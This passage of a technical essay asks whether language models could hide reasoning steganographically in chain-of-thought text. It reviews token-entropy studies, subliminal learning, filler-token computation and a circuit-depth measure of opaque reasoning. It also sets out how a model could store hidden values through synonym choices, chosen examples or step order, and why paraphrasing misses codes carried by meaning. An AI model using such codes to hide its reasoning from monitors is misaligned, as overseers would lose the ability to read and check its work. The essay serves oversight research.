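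The penalty is also much smaller for stating a result openly than for encoding it in synonyms if the reference model would probably have written that result anyway. Suppose the reference model can do the sum itself and would write the correct four-digit total with a probability of 0.9. Writing the total openly then adds 0.15 bits to the penalty, while encoding it in synonyms adds about 13.3 bits.

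Ray's exception is a thought that the reference model would hardly ever write. If its plain wording has a probability of one in a million, writing it takes about 20 bits, while a hint that picks it out from 16 possibilities takes 4. But the hint works only if the network's writing and reading passes already share those 16 possibilities, and an unprecedented thought is unlikely to be among them.

The commenter also suggested giving extra weight in the penalty to function words, punctuation and choices between synonyms. With triple weight, one bit stored in a choice between two equally likely synonyms would be penalized as much as 3 bits stored in the content, so training would push the model more strongly to put the information where people can read it. Ray found the idea interesting but doubted the related proposal to look for codes by comparing the model with its reference, because training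 for better performance changes how the model uses every kind of word to some degree.

Another reader questioned how freely a writer can choose between phrases that mean the same thing. "I'm hungry" and "My stomach is grumbling" differ in tone, and people read such differences as signs of mood or personality. If the surrounding text has set a tone that makes one phrase 90% likely, the choice holds 0.47 bits instead of the 1 bit it would hold if both were equally likely.

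## Where the free choices lie in real reasoning text

The low-information argument shows that a nearly certain word can carry almost no information. Extending this conclusion to a whole chain of thought requires assuming that almost all of its words are nearly certain. Several groups have measured how predictable the tokens in generated text are, mostly without studying hidden codes, and their figures do not support that assumption.

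### How much room a text has

Roger and Greenblatt (2023) made an early measurement of the entropy in model answers in *Preventing Language Models from Hiding Their Reasoning*, as background to their tests of whether rewording a text removes hidden messages. They added up the entropy at every token in answers by Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small Meta model from 2023. The average answer to a maths question had 807 characters and 521 bits of entropy, and the average answer to a general request had 1,274 characters and 783 bits. Assuming four characters per token, both come to about 2.5 bits per token. In principle, the average maths answer had room for 39 four-digit numbers.

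Later measurements on reasoning models are much lower. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, convert entropy into an effective number of choices, so that 1 bit per token means two choices and 2 bits mean four. On multiple-choice science and maths questions, R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a reasoning model trained on the output of DeepSeek's larger R1 model, had 1.23 effective choices per token, or 0.30 bits. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model of the same size, had 1.28 choices, or 0.36 bits. Both figures assume a temperature of 0.6 and a sampler that drops the least likely tokens, both of which reduce the entropy.

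In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, Papamichalis and Ruane (2026) used the network's full probabilities instead. They found 0.81 bits of entropy per token when R1-Distill-1.5B, a much smaller related model, worked through school maths problems.

| Model | Text | Bits per token | Four-digit numbers per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | maths answers | 2.6 | 194 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | school maths | 0.81 | 61 |
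| R1-Distill-1.5B | harder maths | 0.65 | 49 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | school maths | 0.38 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | school maths | 0.13 | 10 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | science and maths questions | 0.36 | 27 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | science and maths questions | 0.30 | 22 |

It isn't clear from these figures whether reasoning models are more predictable than chat models. They were slightly more predictable in Yang and colleagues' results and much less predictable in Papamichalis and Ruane's, but the two studies used different models, questions and sampling settings. The newer figures all fall between about 0.1 and 1 bit per token. Even at 0.30 bits per token, a 10,000-token chain of thought would hold about 3,000 bits, enough for about 225 four-digit numbers.

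Yang and colleagues found that the number of effective choices usually falls as a model writes. When they replaced the model's own text with random tokens, the number of choices jumped and then fell again.

They also found that training a model to be a helpful assistant narrows its choice of words most at the start of a response, in some cases from 12 effective choices per token to 1.2. Gwern's polite opening sentence that stores 25 bits would need about seven tokens at 12 choices per token, but about 95 tokens at 1.2.

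### A minority of tokens holds most of it

Entropy varies widely around this average from token to token. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, collected over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, wrote while solving problems from a US maths competition. About half (50.64%) had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% had an entropy above 0.672. These thresholds correspond to 0.014 and 0.97 bits if the entropies were calculated with natural logarithms, as is usual.

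An entropy of 0.014 bits corresponds to a choice between two words where the rarer one appears about once in 770 times. So the low-information argument is right about half of the text, where the words are even more predictable than in the 99-to-1 cases above. But a fifth of the tokens are about as uncertain as a coin toss, or more so. In 10,000 tokens, the nearly certain half could hold at most 73 bits, while the most uncertain fifth would hold at least 1,940, so ruling out a code in the predictable half rules out very little of the total capacity.

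The nearly certain tokens were mostly word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions. The uncertain ones included "wait", "however", "unless", "thus", "since", "because", "suppose", "assume" and "define". Wang and colleagues call these forking tokens because the reasoning can go in different directions after them. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) found the same pattern in 45.9 million tokens from three other reasoning models, where a few transition words accounted for most of the entropy.

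Wang and colleagues also changed the sampling temperature separately for uncertain and predictable tokens. Lowering it at the uncertain tokens made the model's answers clearly worse, and raising it at the predictable ones could produce nonsense. The second result fits the view that forcing rare words into predictable positions badly disrupts the text.

Reinforcement learning left this pattern largely in place. In a related model, Qwen3-14B, 87% of the positions in the most uncertain fifth were the same before and after training. When Wang and colleagues trained models only on the most uncertain fifth of tokens, the 8B model did about as well as it did with all tokens, and two larger models did better. Training only on the other 80% made the results much worse. The gains from reinforcement learning therefore seem to come mostly from the open choices, which is also where a code should form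 according to Ray's revised argument.

All these measurements use the model's own probabilities, so they would miss a strictly followed code such as the odd-or-even one. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* found the same problem with ordinary numbers. In its tests of shortening chains of thought token by token, keeping low-entropy tokens beat keeping random ones only on maths problems, and it attributed the advantage to the digits. A capable model may be almost certain that "1764" comes after "42 × 42 =", even though a reader who hasn't done the multiplication is not.

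### Function words are not all alike

Several of the least predictable words in that list, such as "since", "because" and "unless", are function words. A word can be grammatical without being predictable, but the common objection treats the two as the same.

Papamichalis and Ruane measured how much of the entropy in reasoning text comes from the choice of content, which they define as tokens outside a list. Their first list contained 71 connectives, such as "wait" and "therefore", plus punctuation and other formatting. For R1-Distill-1.5B on school maths, the choice among content tokens accounted for 62% of the entropy. When they added 81 function words to the list, including articles, prepositions and pronouns, this share fell to 31%. Another 46% came from the choice among listed tokens, and the remaining 23% came from the choice of whether to write a listed token at all.

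The word "the" is still predictable after "one of". Much of the freedom probably comes from places where many function words would fit. A new sentence, for example, can begin with "We", "The", "This", "If" or "So", and each leads to a different sentence.

Other function words leave more room, though how much depends on the case.

A model can often choose more freely between "a" and "the", but the choice usually affects the meaning. "We need a common factor of 12 and 18" is correct, while "We need the common factor of 12 and 18" suggests that there is only one. If the model used this choice to encode information, some of its sentences would be misleading or false.

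The word "that" is often optional. "We know that n is even" and "We know n is even" mean the same thing, so the choice between them is free to carry other information. If a model includes "that" 70% of the time, the choice has an entropy of 0.88 bits. This freedom makes "that" a better carrier than an article or a verb tense, although a length penalty would push the model towards always leaving it out.

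A model may have a free choice between "is" and "was" only once in a text, because later verbs have to match the first. A worked example can begin with "The train is travelling" or "The train was travelling", and if both are equally likely, that choice can carry 1 bit. The next twenty verbs carry almost no further information, so counting each one as a separate choice would greatly overstate how much the wording can hold.

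Connectives hold more than any of these, but they also affect what follows. In R1-Distill-1.5B, the choice of connective carried 1.16 bits of information about the first content token after it, as one would expect, since "but" and "so" lead to different continuations. A model that picked its connectives to store a number would also change the course of its argument, unless it kept to close synonyms such as "so" and "thus".

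### Small tendencies in long texts

Even a slight preference for certain function words can identify a writer. In 1787 and 1788 Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published the *Federalist Papers*, a series of 85 essays, under a shared pen name. Hamilton and Madison both had a claim to twelve of them. In *Inference and Disputed Authorship* (1964), the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace compared how often each man used words such as "by", "to" and "upon", and concluded that Madison wrote all twelve.

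Hamilton used "upon" about 3.2 times per 1,000 words and Madison about 0.2 times. A 2,000-word essay by Hamilton would contain six or seven on average, while one by Madison would most often contain none. If the words fell independently, an essay of this length with no "upon" at all would be about 400 times likelier under Madison's rate than under Hamilton's. (Words cluster in real prose, so the true ratio is lower.)

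So one minor word can nearly settle a question with two possible answers, but only over a whole essay. A reader who looks only for "upon" learns on average about 0.001 bits about the author from each word of text. At that rate, conveying a four-digit number would take about 12,000 words. Mosteller and Wallace combined evidence from thirty words. If all thirty were as revealing as "upon", a text of about 400 words would be enough, but most were much weaker.

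The method also depends on the whole text having one author, so that every page adds evidence about the same person. In step-by-step working, the result to be stored keeps changing, so a tendency that shows only over several hundred words is too slow to record it. Such a tendency could at most carry something that stays fixed through a long text, such as a guess about which of two answers is right.

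### Four kinds of free choice

Papamichalis and Ruane divided the entropy using word lists. For a code, what a choice changes in the text matters more. The table sorts the open choices by what they change, and gives the most information each example could hold if all its options were equally likely.

| Kind of choice | Example | Most it can hold | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and layout | "color" or "colour" | 1 bit | Writers keep to one spelling, so the choice comes once per text |
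| Synonyms | "so", "thus" or "hence" | 1.6 bits | Tone and habit favour one of them |
| Order of steps | five checks that do not depend on each other | 6.9 bits | Dependent steps have only one order |
| Example or approach | a number from 1 to 1,000 to test a formula on | 10 bits | Writers prefer small or round numbers |

The order of steps can hold a lot of information, because the number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of steps. Eight independent checks can be written in 40,320 orders, enough to store any four-digit number without adding a word. But a reader can't work out the number until most of the checks are on the page. And hidden computation is most useful to a model in long chains where each step depends on the one before, so the model can't choose their order.

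The choice of an example can carry as much information in one or two tokens as ten choices between two equally likely synonyms. Suppose a model tests a formula by writing "for example, take n = 37". If 37 is also an intermediate result from another part of the problem, the sentence stores that result in plain digits while appearing only to test the formula.

The context did not determine the number, so a later reader can learn something from it, and the low-information argument doesn't apply. The sentence also looks normal, since almost any small number would have fit. If the reference model gives the numbers equal probability, the KL penalty per bit is the same as for a choice between equally likely synonyms.

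### Codes carried by meaning

Roger has said that he worries more about codes carried by a text's meaning than by its wording, because rewording is supposed to keep the meaning and so would leave a code in the meaning intact. He also guessed that models at the time made equally little use of both kinds.

Roger and Greenblatt explain why such choices are hard to remove. The model that rewords the text has to be weaker than the one that wrote it, or it might be able to read the hidden code and pass it on. A weaker model may recognize that an example was a free choice and still be unable to find another that works. It may also not understand a computer program well enough to know whether it can safely swap two function calls, so it has to keep their order.

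Their most extreme example is a large prime number in a cryptographic program. About 2¹⁰¹³ primes have 1,024 binary digits, so choosing one could in principle encode about 1,013 bits, nearly twice as many as an average maths answer by Llama-2-7B-Chat.

They suggest reducing the number of free choices. Developers could mark a text down if it uses an unusual example where a standard one exists, such as the first example in the Wikipedia article on the subject. They could also require primes to come from a common software library and code to follow rules that leave fewer choices open. If the rules allow only one example, the choice holds zero bits. This is easier for textbook explanations than for new problems, which have no standard example yet.

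But codes in content also have drawbacks. The choice of method affects the reasoning much more than a choice between synonyms does. If one method takes 300 tokens and another takes 500, a model that uses each half the time to store 1 bit writes 100 more tokens on average than one that always uses the shorter method. A good test case for a formula is also rarely the number the model will use later.

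As with codes in wording, a model could simply state the result instead of hiding it, so the fourth premise, that hiding a result works better than stating it, is still in doubt here. The first premise, that the text has room for hidden content, clearly holds.

A code is also harder to distinguish from ordinary reasoning in the choice of content than in the choice of wording. A model might choose n = 37 as an example because an interim result suggests that the formula fails there. The choice then depends on that result, as it would in a code, but a reader could work out why. The number becomes a hidden store only if later steps use it for something that the text never mentions.

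### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning, an effect that at first looks like models reading hidden messages in each other's text. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers and separators, and train a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining replies without telling it anything about cats. After training, the student names cats as its favourite animal more often than before.

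The numbers must therefore depend on the teacher's instructions in a way that a human reader wouldn't notice. A random three-digit number can hold nearly 10 bits, so lists of them have far more room for hidden information than prose does. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier work that traced most of the effect to rare positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. Hiding these positions from the student during training mostly removes the effect. This supports part of the case for steganographic reasoning by showing that a model's internal state can influence its free choices without anyone intending it.

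But the student acquires the trait through training, which slightly changes its weights, the numbers that determine how the network computes, with each example. The trait appears only after thousands of these changes. In a chain of thought, the weights stay the same, and a later forward pass has to recover a stored result from a single text. Each training example also carries far less information than a stored result would. Picking out one animal from a thousand takes about 10 bits, or a thousandth of a bit per example over 10,000 examples. As with the *Federalist Papers*, this works only because every example points to the same answer.

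The student also picks up the teacher's preference imprecisely. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) repeated the procedure with 30 favourite colours and found that training on one teacher's numbers often made the student more likely to name similar colours too. A preference can be passed on approximately, but a model can't finish a multiplication correctly with only an approximate intermediate result.

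The effect can be fragile too. Nief and colleagues trained students with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to a network and leaves the original weights unchanged. With the best size of add-on, a student that had learned from a teacher that favored wolves mentioned them in 50% of its answers, compared with 9% before training. The figure fell to 13% when they removed the standard opening instruction used in training. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in some of OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works.

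*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* reports that making a model more likely to write "owl" can also make it more likely to write "087", and that putting "087" in a prompt can make the model favour owls. This needs no training on number lists, because the two tokens are already linked inside the network. So a token that means nothing to a person can influence what a model writes later in the same text, but it only shifts a preference and does not convey an exact number.

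## What is computed at a predictable word, as opposed to what the word says

When context makes the word "the" nearly certain, a later reader learns almost nothing from it, but the network still runs all its layers, as it does for every token. DeepSeek V3, a large open model that Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) examined in *Reading Between the Dots*, computes about 7,000 numbers at each of some 60 layers, or around 420,000 numbers for every "the".

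These numbers add no information to the text, because the text determines all of them, but computing them still takes work. For example, a problem that mentions 4,127 and 6,389 already determines their product, but a reader still has to multiply them to find it. Once the network has worked something out at one position, later positions can read it from the cache at higher layers, whatever word is at the earlier position.

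The model predicts each word at the position before it. In "one of the largest", the pass that reads "of" predicts "the", which is easy. The pass that reads "the" predicts "largest", which is much harder, and produces the activations stored at "the".

Easy predictions may leave some layers free for other computation, as Gwern suggested. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) examined which word a model would choose if it stopped after each layer. In two models with 32 layers, words such as "the" first became the top choice around layer 5 on average, and nouns, verbs and adjectives nearer layer 20. But models also first predict very common words before they have processed much context, so an early correct prediction doesn't show that the later layers are idle or that they do something else.

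Ordinary training can teach a network to do useful computation at predictable words. A network trained on human text never reads its own words, but it does read its own activations from earlier positions, and Sheffield and colleagues point out that training constantly adjusts the middle layers to be more useful to later passes. The network could therefore learn to do preparatory work at a comma without inventing any code.

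### How much context sits at articles and commas

In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the earlier text can be recovered from a single token's activations. They ran text through a model and kept the activations from every layer at one token. They then trained a small network to combine these into one list of numbers, and a copy of the model to reconstruct everything before the token from that list alone. The score was the surprisal of the real text under the copy's predictions, so a lower score meant that the activations held more context.

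On fragments of Wikipedia articles, punctuation and determiners (words such as "the" and "this") had the lowest scores in all the models tested, and nouns had some of the highest. Razzhigaev and colleagues suggest that models use minor words to collect the meaning of a passage. But the test measures what a specially trained reader can extract from the activations, and the model may not use all of it.

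They then deleted such words from test questions. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, Llama-3-8B scored 43.0% on the original text, 41.5% without articles, 41.9% without punctuation, and 35.1% without punctuation or stop words (very common words such as "and"). Deleting a word removes its meaning as well as its position, so they also had GPT-4o delete only what it judged unnecessary, and the score still fell to 40.3%.

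These results are weaker evidence than they appear. On a second test, with facts scattered through long documents, deleting the articles made no difference to Llama-3-8B's score. Mistral-7B's score fell from 37.3% to 31.2% after GPT-4o's careful deletions, and to 31.4% after deleting every stop word and punctuation mark. If the harm came from losing places to store context, GPT-4o's deletions should have done less harm, because they removed fewer tokens.

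A better test leaves the text alone and changes the activations. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) did this in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, with three small models they had trained to judge statements against a few facts and rules. One layer at a time, they set to zero either the activations at full stops and question marks or all the other activations. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient for good answers in 5 of 12 layers of GPT-2, 1 of 24 layers of a DeepSeek model, and no layer of Google's Gemma. Part of the GPT-2 result may reflect the question mark's place at the end of the prompt, just before the answer.

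They also moved activations between texts. For example, they replaced the activations at the full stop after "Dave is nice" with those from the full stop after "Ben is purple", then asked the model whether Ben was purple. In the DeepSeek model, the answers matched the transplanted sentence about 60% of the time when the swap was at layer 4, and about 20% at other layers. The swap also had the most effect at layer 4 in GPT-2, but it had almost no effect in Gemma. So some models gather a sentence's content at its full stop, but not all do.

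*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) tried adding tokens instead. Over distances of 40 to 80 tokens, extra commas at clause boundaries slowed the decline of a model's predictions more than comparable content words did. The position of the commas mattered more than their number. But the rate of decline did not predict how well a model could retrieve facts from the text, so it is doubtful that models depend on commas for recall.

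### Dots in place of reasoning

Even a comma means something, so it is hard to separate the work done at its position from the effect of the comma itself. Filler tokens make this easier because they are the same for every question. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a small 4-layer transformer to solve a puzzle called 3SUM, with a row of dots between the question and the answer.

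The puzzle is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero in every digit, keeping only the last digit of each sum and carrying nothing. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three numbers qualify, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10, which ends in 0.

A list of 12 numbers contains 220 triples but only 66 pairs. One way to find three numbers that sum to zero is to add each pair and check whether a third number cancels the sum. The pairs can be checked independently, so the network can give each pair its own dot. One layer adds the pair, the next compares the sum with the whole list, and the answer position checks whether there was a match at any dot.

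With dots, the network got 100% on lists of 12 three-digit numbers. Without them it got 66%, which is close to guessing, even though it had five times as many training steps. On lists of 6 numbers, it could learn the puzzle with or without dots.

Pfau and colleagues checked that a trained network was using the dots to compute by freezing most of it and retraining only its last attention layer to answer from fewer dots. On lists of 14, accuracy reached 98% with 60% of the dots. We would expect roughly this result if the network were adding pairs, since the full row had 184 dots for 91 pairs.

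In a second puzzle, the network had to count pairs of numbers that add up to zero. The key for decoding the numbers came at the end of the list, so the network couldn't start counting while reading them. Accuracy was 78.7% with no intermediate tokens, 93.6% with filler and 95.1% with written steps.

The network needed special training to use the dots. In the successful 3SUM runs, half the training examples had dots and the other half had the pair sums written out. When the network trained on dots alone, its accuracy on lists of 14 stayed at about 71%, no better than when it answered immediately. Pfau and colleagues also tried training it with written solutions in which later steps depended on earlier results, as in most human reasoning. In eight of nine runs, it did not learn to use the dots.

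### Which problems more positions can help with

Dots suit problems where a solver can check many combinations separately. In 3SUM, for example, the task is to determine whether any three inputs sum to zero, and with enough dots the model can use a different dot to check each combination. As in the earlier toy model, extra dots do not let the model carry out a longer chain of dependent steps.

A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in the complexity class TC⁰, which are roughly those that a fixed number of layers of simple gates can solve for inputs of any length. Pfau and colleagues explain that adding dots doesn't take the transformer beyond TC⁰, as long as the number of dots grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. Written steps can take it beyond TC⁰. Finding whether a route exists between two points on a large map is one problem believed to lie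 outside the class.

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves a sharper limit for a simplified transformer in which each attention unit reads only one position. The task is to determine whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. A network that writes out its steps can keep a running answer, "odd" or "even", so the number of steps grows in proportion to the string's length. If it can write only dots, the number of dots must grow faster than any fixed power of that length. Real transformers spread their attention over many positions, so the proof doesn't cover them directly.

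### Filler in current models

The early commercial models Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 scored the same on common tests with filler as without it. Several groups have since found gains from filler in models that were not specially trained to use it.

*Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12.4 percentage points on multiple-choice questions in fairly small open models. The smaller models tended to gain more, and almost any filler helped them. This makes it hard to tell whether the gains came from extra computation or from a general sensitivity to the layout of the prompt.

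Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 larger models in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, either directly or after the numbers 1 to 100 as filler. The table gives the accuracy of some of these models without and with the filler.

| Model | Multi-step arithmetic | 4-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
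| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% → 40.2% | 61.0% → 65.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |

The type of filler also mattered. Counting did not improve Qwen3-235B's accuracy on multiplication, but some other sequences did. In a larger Qwen model, lists of animals or fruits cut accuracy on multiplication to nearly zero, because the model wrote at length instead of giving short answers.

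Some of the gain from filler does not come from computation on the question. Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from reading the question, and filler still improved Qwen3-235B's multiplication when the prompt had no worked examples. The model could not have been working on the problem at those positions, so the filler must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how the model spread its attention. The researchers also tried to increase the gain in this model through reinforcement learning and through training on examples, but neither produced a gain from filler that lasted at test time.

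Brauer and colleagues' experiments on DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, another large Chinese model, provide better evidence of silent work. One task was a short chain of equations, such as "ab = 51, da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79?" A solver has to compute 102, 81, 243 and finally 164. With filler, DeepSeek V3's accuracy on this task rose from 31% to 61%, and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Gains on other tasks were smaller. When DeepSeek V3 had to add two numbers it had to recall, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, its accuracy rose only from 21% to 24%.

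The filler helped only when it came after the question, as expected if the model uses it to work on the problem. A model can also produce the filler itself. Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to reason in writing, did so in 71% of attempts when Brauer and colleagues asked it not to reason in words. In those attempts, counting to 25 raised its accuracy on the equations from 28.7% to 45.8%.

### Reading the work done at the dots

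Brauer and colleagues examined the models with the logit lens, which applies the network's final scoring step to activations from a middle layer to show which tokens they most resemble. In the task with two facts, the first number appeared at the early dots, the second at later dots, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. For tungsten and carbon, the two numbers would be 74 and 6, and the sum 80. When the model got the sum wrong, both numbers usually still appeared, but the correct sum did not.

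A model's activations can contain a number that the model doesn't use, so they also swapped cached activations between questions. In two questions that asked the model to add the same number to different facts, they replaced the activations at the first question's dots with those from the second's. This raised the second question's answer from about 96th to 11th among the tokens the model might write, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. In a similar test with two facts, swapping only the 12 positions where the first fact was easiest to read produced 93% of the effect of swapping all the dots.

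So the dots held specific numbers that affected the answer, although the text was identical every time. But the computation looked more like one forward pass spread over more positions than like a written solution. In the equations task, the intermediate values appeared at successively deeper layers, in the same order as when the model answered without filler. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before it was written. This comparison covers only one task, and Brauer and colleagues do not claim it proves the two methods differ.

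Observers could also read much of this silent computation. An automatic procedure given only the activations, not the question, identified the intermediate values in 82% to 94% of the correctly answered examples. These values were single numbers or names, and the method might miss anything harder to put into one word.

### A formal measure of silent depth

The earlier count of serial depth used layers, but "layer" has no fixed meaning across designs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore define depth using circuits of simple gates. In a later revision of this definition by Sheffield and colleagues, each gate takes two 32-bit numbers and produces one. Adding 8 numbers takes 3 steps, because the gates can first form 4 sums, then 2, then 1. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up.

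An opaque path is a route through a circuit that avoids every readable point, such as a written token. A computation has depth at most D if some circuit can reproduce it with no opaque path longer than D. The circuit may have at most 10²⁶ gates, because without a limit an enormous lookup table could replace almost any computation and make it look shallow.

For a standard transformer with L layers, d numbers per token at each layer and a text of S tokens, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

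depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

with each logarithm rounded up. Take a model with 100 layers and 8,192 numbers per token. At 1,024 tokens its depth is 100 × (52 + 10 + 17) = 7,900. At about a million tokens it is 100 × (52 + 20 + 17) = 8,900. A thousand times as much text therefore adds only 13% to the depth, because attention has to add up more terms. The amount of parallel work grows at least a thousandfold.

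All published figures are upper bounds on circuit depth, because finding the shallowest possible circuit is too hard. They also depend on the type of gate. For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a depth of 4,490 by hand, while Sheffield and colleagues got 1,954 with more flexible gates. By the newer count, no open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000.

The measure can also be misleading. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores unusually high because it repeatedly rescales groups of 16 numbers, which is very unlikely to be hidden reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues consider this a flaw in their definition.

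Depth has grown slowly. In open models it has risen roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that depth will double every three to four years if training compute keeps growing fivefold each year. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of its current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

### What counts as readable

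These estimates depend heavily on which points count as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts many tokens at once, revises them in rounds, and passes other information between rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that DiffusionGemma's depth is 1.1 times that of a comparable ordinary model if people can read what passes between rounds, and 28.6 times if they cannot.

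Sheffield and colleagues set three main conditions for a readable point. First, the model must have learned to produce its outputs there from material people can understand, such as text, code or images. Second, developers must not have added new outputs without human meanings or changed the model to treat its tokens as some other kind of data. Third, they must not have trained it by passing corrections back through the tokens as if the tokens were ordinary activations.

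The main advantage of the definition is that someone can check all this before training starts. But the definition doesn't depend on what the model later writes, so tokens would still count as readable if reinforcement learning turned the chain of thought into gibberish, or if they carried a steganographic code.

Sheffield and colleagues considered a stricter rule limiting how much text a model may write in one pass. They mention an argument that this could make steganographic reasoning more likely by increasing the incentive to pack more into each token, but they are unsure whether it is convincing.

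### Where predictable words still impose a limit

The low-information argument applies only to what a reader can learn from the words, which are all a person sees. A later forward pass also reads the cache, so it can use a result computed at the position of "the" even if that word was certain to appear.

The limit on how much information words can carry matters again when a hidden computation needs more serial steps than the model has layers. Suppose a model with 100 layers has to do 10,000 steps in series, one per layer, without writing any of them openly. It must pass on an interim result 99 times through its choice of tokens. If each result is a four-digit number, passing it on takes 13.3 bits. Yang and colleagues measured an average of 0.30 bits per token in a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model. At that rate, the 100-layer model would need about 44 tokens per result and 4,400 in all,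 even if encoding and decoding used no layers. If it could use only nearly certain words, which carry at most 0.014 bits each, it would need about 94,000 tokens.

A task that fits within the 100 layers needs no handover. For example, a model can retrieve the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon and add them while writing only dots.

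## Whether a model can learn to write and read such a code

A 100-layer model that had to do 10,000 hidden steps in series would have to pass on an interim result through its choice of words 99 times. Ordinary reasoning text has enough free choices of wording to store these results. But storing a result is only part of what the model must do at each handover, and training has to teach it every part.

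### One round of hidden working

Suppose a model is writing about train times while tracking whether a running total is odd or even. It writes "so" when the total is odd and "therefore" when it is even. Its last such word was "so", and the next number to add is 7. The network must now do four things.

1. Read. It has to find the last "so" or "therefore" and recover "odd" from it.
2. Update. It has to add 7, which makes the total even.
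3. Write. It has to make "therefore" the likely next connective.
4. Continue the visible text. The sentence about trains still has to be correct and sound natural.

The network can start this work while processing the words in between and cache partial results. But only layers above the one that produced a result can use it, so all the steps from reading "so" to choosing "therefore" have to fit within the depth of one forward pass.

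Writing the code can also conflict with writing about trains. If the next sentence contradicts the last one, it needs "but", and neither code word fits. The model then has to wait for a later sentence to encode "even", and the later pass has to ignore this "but". Writing and reading the code therefore require the same rule for which word choices were free, meaning not forced by the content, as well as the same meanings for the code words.

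In steganographic messaging, the writer doesn't have to update the values it hides, because it already has them. Ciphered reasoning requires a model to read, update and write values, but not to maintain a visible text. Only steganographic reasoning requires all four.

(A running odd-or-even total keeps the example short. A transformer could also look at all the numbers at once and count the odd ones, without storing anything in its words.)

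### How errors build up

Suppose each round works 90% of the time and otherwise leaves the wrong one of the two values. After ten rounds, the stored value is correct only about 55% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. All ten rounds succeed in 35% of runs. Another 20% of runs contain an even number of errors, which cancel out. For an error rate e and n rounds,

chance of a correct final value = ½ + ½ (1 − 2e)ⁿ

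With a four-digit number, a second error almost never undoes the first, so the chance is close to (1 − e)ⁿ.

| Reliability per round | Odd or even, 10 rounds | Odd or even, 100 rounds | Four-digit number, 10 rounds | Four-digit number, 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 55% | 50% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 91% | 57% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 91% | 99% | 90% |

The 100-layer model has 99 handovers, so each would need to be about 99.9% reliable for the model to finish with the right four-digit number nine times in ten.

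A model can raise its reliability by writing each value more than once. If it writes an odd-or-even value at three free choices and a later pass takes the majority, the value after ten rounds is correct 78% of the time instead of 55%. Five copies raise this to 92%, but use five times as many choices as a single copy. Repetition also corrects only mistakes in individual words. If the network made its mistake while adding the 7, all five copies will have the same wrong value.

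Errors build up in open reasoning too, but a model can write "wait", go back and redo a step. In a hidden calculation, any check that took more than one forward pass would also have to use the code. The forum post *llms are trained to assume their output is perfect* suggests that models have trouble correcting their mistakes because they are trained only on correct text. If that is right, a model would tend to keep using a wrong stored value in later passes.

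### What fixed text teaches

While a network is learning from human text, it never reads its own words, so it gains nothing by leaving itself a code, as a commenter under Roger's 2022 post pointed out. Such training would also remove an existing code. Human authors don't choose between "so" and "therefore" according to whether some total is odd. If they use each word half the time, the best prediction is 50% for each, with an average surprisal of 1 bit. A network that gave one word 90% probability for odd totals and the other 90% for even totals would average 1.74 bits, and training would push it back towards 50%.

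The same commenter considered whether a model might invent a code while reasoning and then adopt it. Writing down a plan doesn't change the network's weights. The model could follow the plan for the rest of that text, where a reader could see it too, but it would begin the next text without it. The commenter also thought developers could probably train a model to decode a letter-shifting cipher step by step, but that it would be very surprising if a model began doing so just from training on web text.

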